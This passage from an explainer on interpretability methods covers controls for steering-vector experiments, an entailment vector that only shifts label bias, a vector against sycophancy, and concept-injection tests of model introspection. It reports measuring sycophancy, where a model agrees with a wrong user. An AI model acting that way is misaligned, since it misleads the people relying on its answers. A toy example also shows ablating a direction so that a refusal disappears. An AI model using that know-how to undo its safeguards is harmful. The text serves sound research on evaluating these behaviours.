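*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) examined a vector that seemed to repair a model's logic. Llama 3.2 1B was given a premise and a statement, and had to answer "entailment" if the statement followed from the premise or "contradiction" if it conflicted with it. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

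The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it solved nearly all of the 11,427 entailment problems and none of the 4,957 contradiction problems. Yuan and Vlachos built a vector at layer 13 of 16 by subtracting the average activation on failed problems from the average on solved ones. Since the solved problems were entailments and the failed ones were contradictions, the vector contrasted the two labels as well as good and bad reasoning.

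At α = 1.5, the vector raised accuracy on contradiction problems from 0% to 100% without harming the entailment problems. But the researchers had applied it only to the contradiction problems, and choosing those problems required knowing the answers. They then tested what the vector had changed:

1. Find rules that the unsteered model already handles at least 95% of the time.
2. Steer on all problems that use these rules.
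3. Count the lost answers and see what the model says instead.

On 500 entailment problems, steering with the vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were "contradiction". A vector that repairs reasoning should not change answers that were already correct.

A steering vector that pushes every answer towards one label by the same amount can correct some answers and spoil others without changing the model's reasoning. Suppose the logit for "entailment" exceeds the logit for "contradiction" by 2 on a contradiction problem, and by 2.5 and 4 on two entailment problems. A vector that reduces each gap by 3 changes them to −1, −0.5 and 1. The model now gets the contradiction problem right and the first entailment problem wrong.

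Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, changing the label logits directly by a constant 3 gave the same accuracy as the vector on the contradiction problems and on three other reasoning tests. In the second, steering only the final label gave 100% accuracy on the contradiction problems, while steering only the reasoning that the model wrote before the label gave 0%.

According to the paper's text, no strength fixed the contradiction problems without ruining the entailment problems, but its table of strengths gives 100% accuracy on the full dataset at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the table is right, the model could already tell the two kinds of problem apart but was too inclined to answer "entailment". In the invented example, reducing every lead by 2.2 instead of 3 would solve all three problems. The vector would still only shift the choice of label, but at the right strength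 that would be a useful correction.

### Controls matched by disruption

Yuan and Vlachos also made a vector after randomly shuffling the labels that marked which problems were solved, and steering with it again scored 100% on the contradiction problems. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Luo and colleagues found in SteerCheck that a vector made with shuffled labels can still point in largely the same direction as one made with the correct labels.

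Like one of Raj's sets of controls, those in SteerCheck match the real vector in disruption instead of length, because a model may react strongly to a push in one direction and hardly notice an equally long push in another. Luo and colleagues measure disruption as the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions on neutral prompts. For a vector of length 1 and a small α,

disruption ≈ ½ × α² × s

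where s is the model's sensitivity to that direction. Suppose s is 0.8 for the real vector and 0.05 for a random one. At equal length, the random vector causes only a sixteenth of the disruption, so it may lose the comparison just because the model barely registers it. To bring both to a disruption of 0.1, the real vector needs α = 0.5 and the random one α = 2.

Luo and colleagues applied this test to a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B, which raised the lead of the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23. They compared it with 320 controls of each of three kinds:

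| Control vectors | Effect at the 95th percentile | Controls that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 |

The random controls raised the lead by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect, so part of that effect may have come from disruption alone. Reversing the real vector lowered the lead by 3.90, so the rest of the effect depended on direction.

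The real vector did not clearly outperform the shuffled controls under the strict threshold set in advance. But the four controls that did better than it all had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, so they were nearly the same vector. Controls with a similarity of only about 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect. The experiment therefore shows that the general direction matters, but it does not single out this particular vector.

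Steering again had the opposite of its average effect on some questions, lowering the lead by at least 1.5 on seven of the 128. Luo and colleagues also tested two models on 64 new facts, with the user either right or wrong about each, and scored the answers in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering improved the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but when the user was right, it lowered the score in three of them. As in Buchan's two-sided test, making the model contradict the user could be mistaken for making it correct the user's errors.

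The test is demanding but possible to pass. A vector for switching from English to French passed every comparison in both Qwen3 14B and a DeepSeek model.

### Concept injection and introspection

Researchers have also used steering to test whether a model can detect its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they used a method called concept injection, adding a vector for a concept and asking the model about its mental state. If they add an ocean vector and the model reports an injected thought about the ocean, the model appears to have detected that thought through introspection.

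A model can name an injected concept without noticing the injection, because an ocean vector makes it more likely to mention the ocean whatever the question. A strong injection might also make the model say "yes" more often in general. Comparing injected trials with untouched ones can't rule this out, because the bias would appear only in the injected trials. *Introspection or entropy?* therefore checks whether injection also raises "yes" answers to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

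A model that detects an injection into its activations may still be unable to identify the change as internal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) compares injections with changes to the model's input and finds that models can't reliably tell them apart. The models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran the main experiments on a wide range of models in December and tested several of these alternatives. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection. A model's habit of denying that it has mental states may also hide a real ability. The strongest candidates for introspection are closed models that outsiders can't examine in this way, and Shiller thinks researchers with access should now have to show that these models are different.

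### What an intervention can establish

Steering is still much stronger causal evidence than a correlation. A probe's reading depends on the prompt, so some other feature of the prompt may explain both the reading and the behaviour, as it probably did for Gemma's 84 francs. A researcher who adds v makes the same change whatever the prompt contains. If the behaviour then changes more than it does with well-matched controls, the change along v must have caused it.

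A successful steer does not establish that the model normally works this way. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing whether the effect is specific and whether it transfers to other kinds of input. Ideally, changes along v should also combine with the model's other calculations as the proposed explanation predicts.

A researcher can also keep the push within its natural range. With v scaled to length 1, this means replacing the component of one prompt's activation along v with the component from another real prompt:

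h → h + (component in the other prompt − component in this prompt) × v

In the invented model, the direction (0, 0, 1) fails this test because the third number is always zero, so exchanging it changes nothing. But (0, 1, 1) still passes. Giving a harmless request the component of a harmful one produces (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the model refuses because 0.5 exceeds 0.4. Although the component is ordinary, ordinary text never produces this activation as a whole. The same can happen when natural activations lie on a curve and the push is straight. The test therefore has to check the whole activation, not only its component along v.

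Removing the component along (0, 1, 1) from a harmful request suggests that the model doesn't use that direction to refuse. The activation changes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0.5, −0.5), whose first and third numbers still add up to 0.5, and the model still refuses. Removing the component along (1, 0, 0) instead leaves (0, 1, 0), and the refusal disappears. This check can miss a direction the model does use if another mechanism takes over once that direction is removed, so it works best alongside steering.

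A vector could pass all these tests and still be mislabelled. The model that Yuan and Vlachos studied presumably uses some direction to choose between "entailment" and "contradiction", and their vector seems to act along it. The vector would also work on any number of new contradiction problems, because better reasoning and a preference for "contradiction" give the same answer there. Only the entailment problems could distinguish the two explanations. Testing a vector's label therefore requires identifying the most plausible alternative and finding inputs on which the two predict different behaviour.
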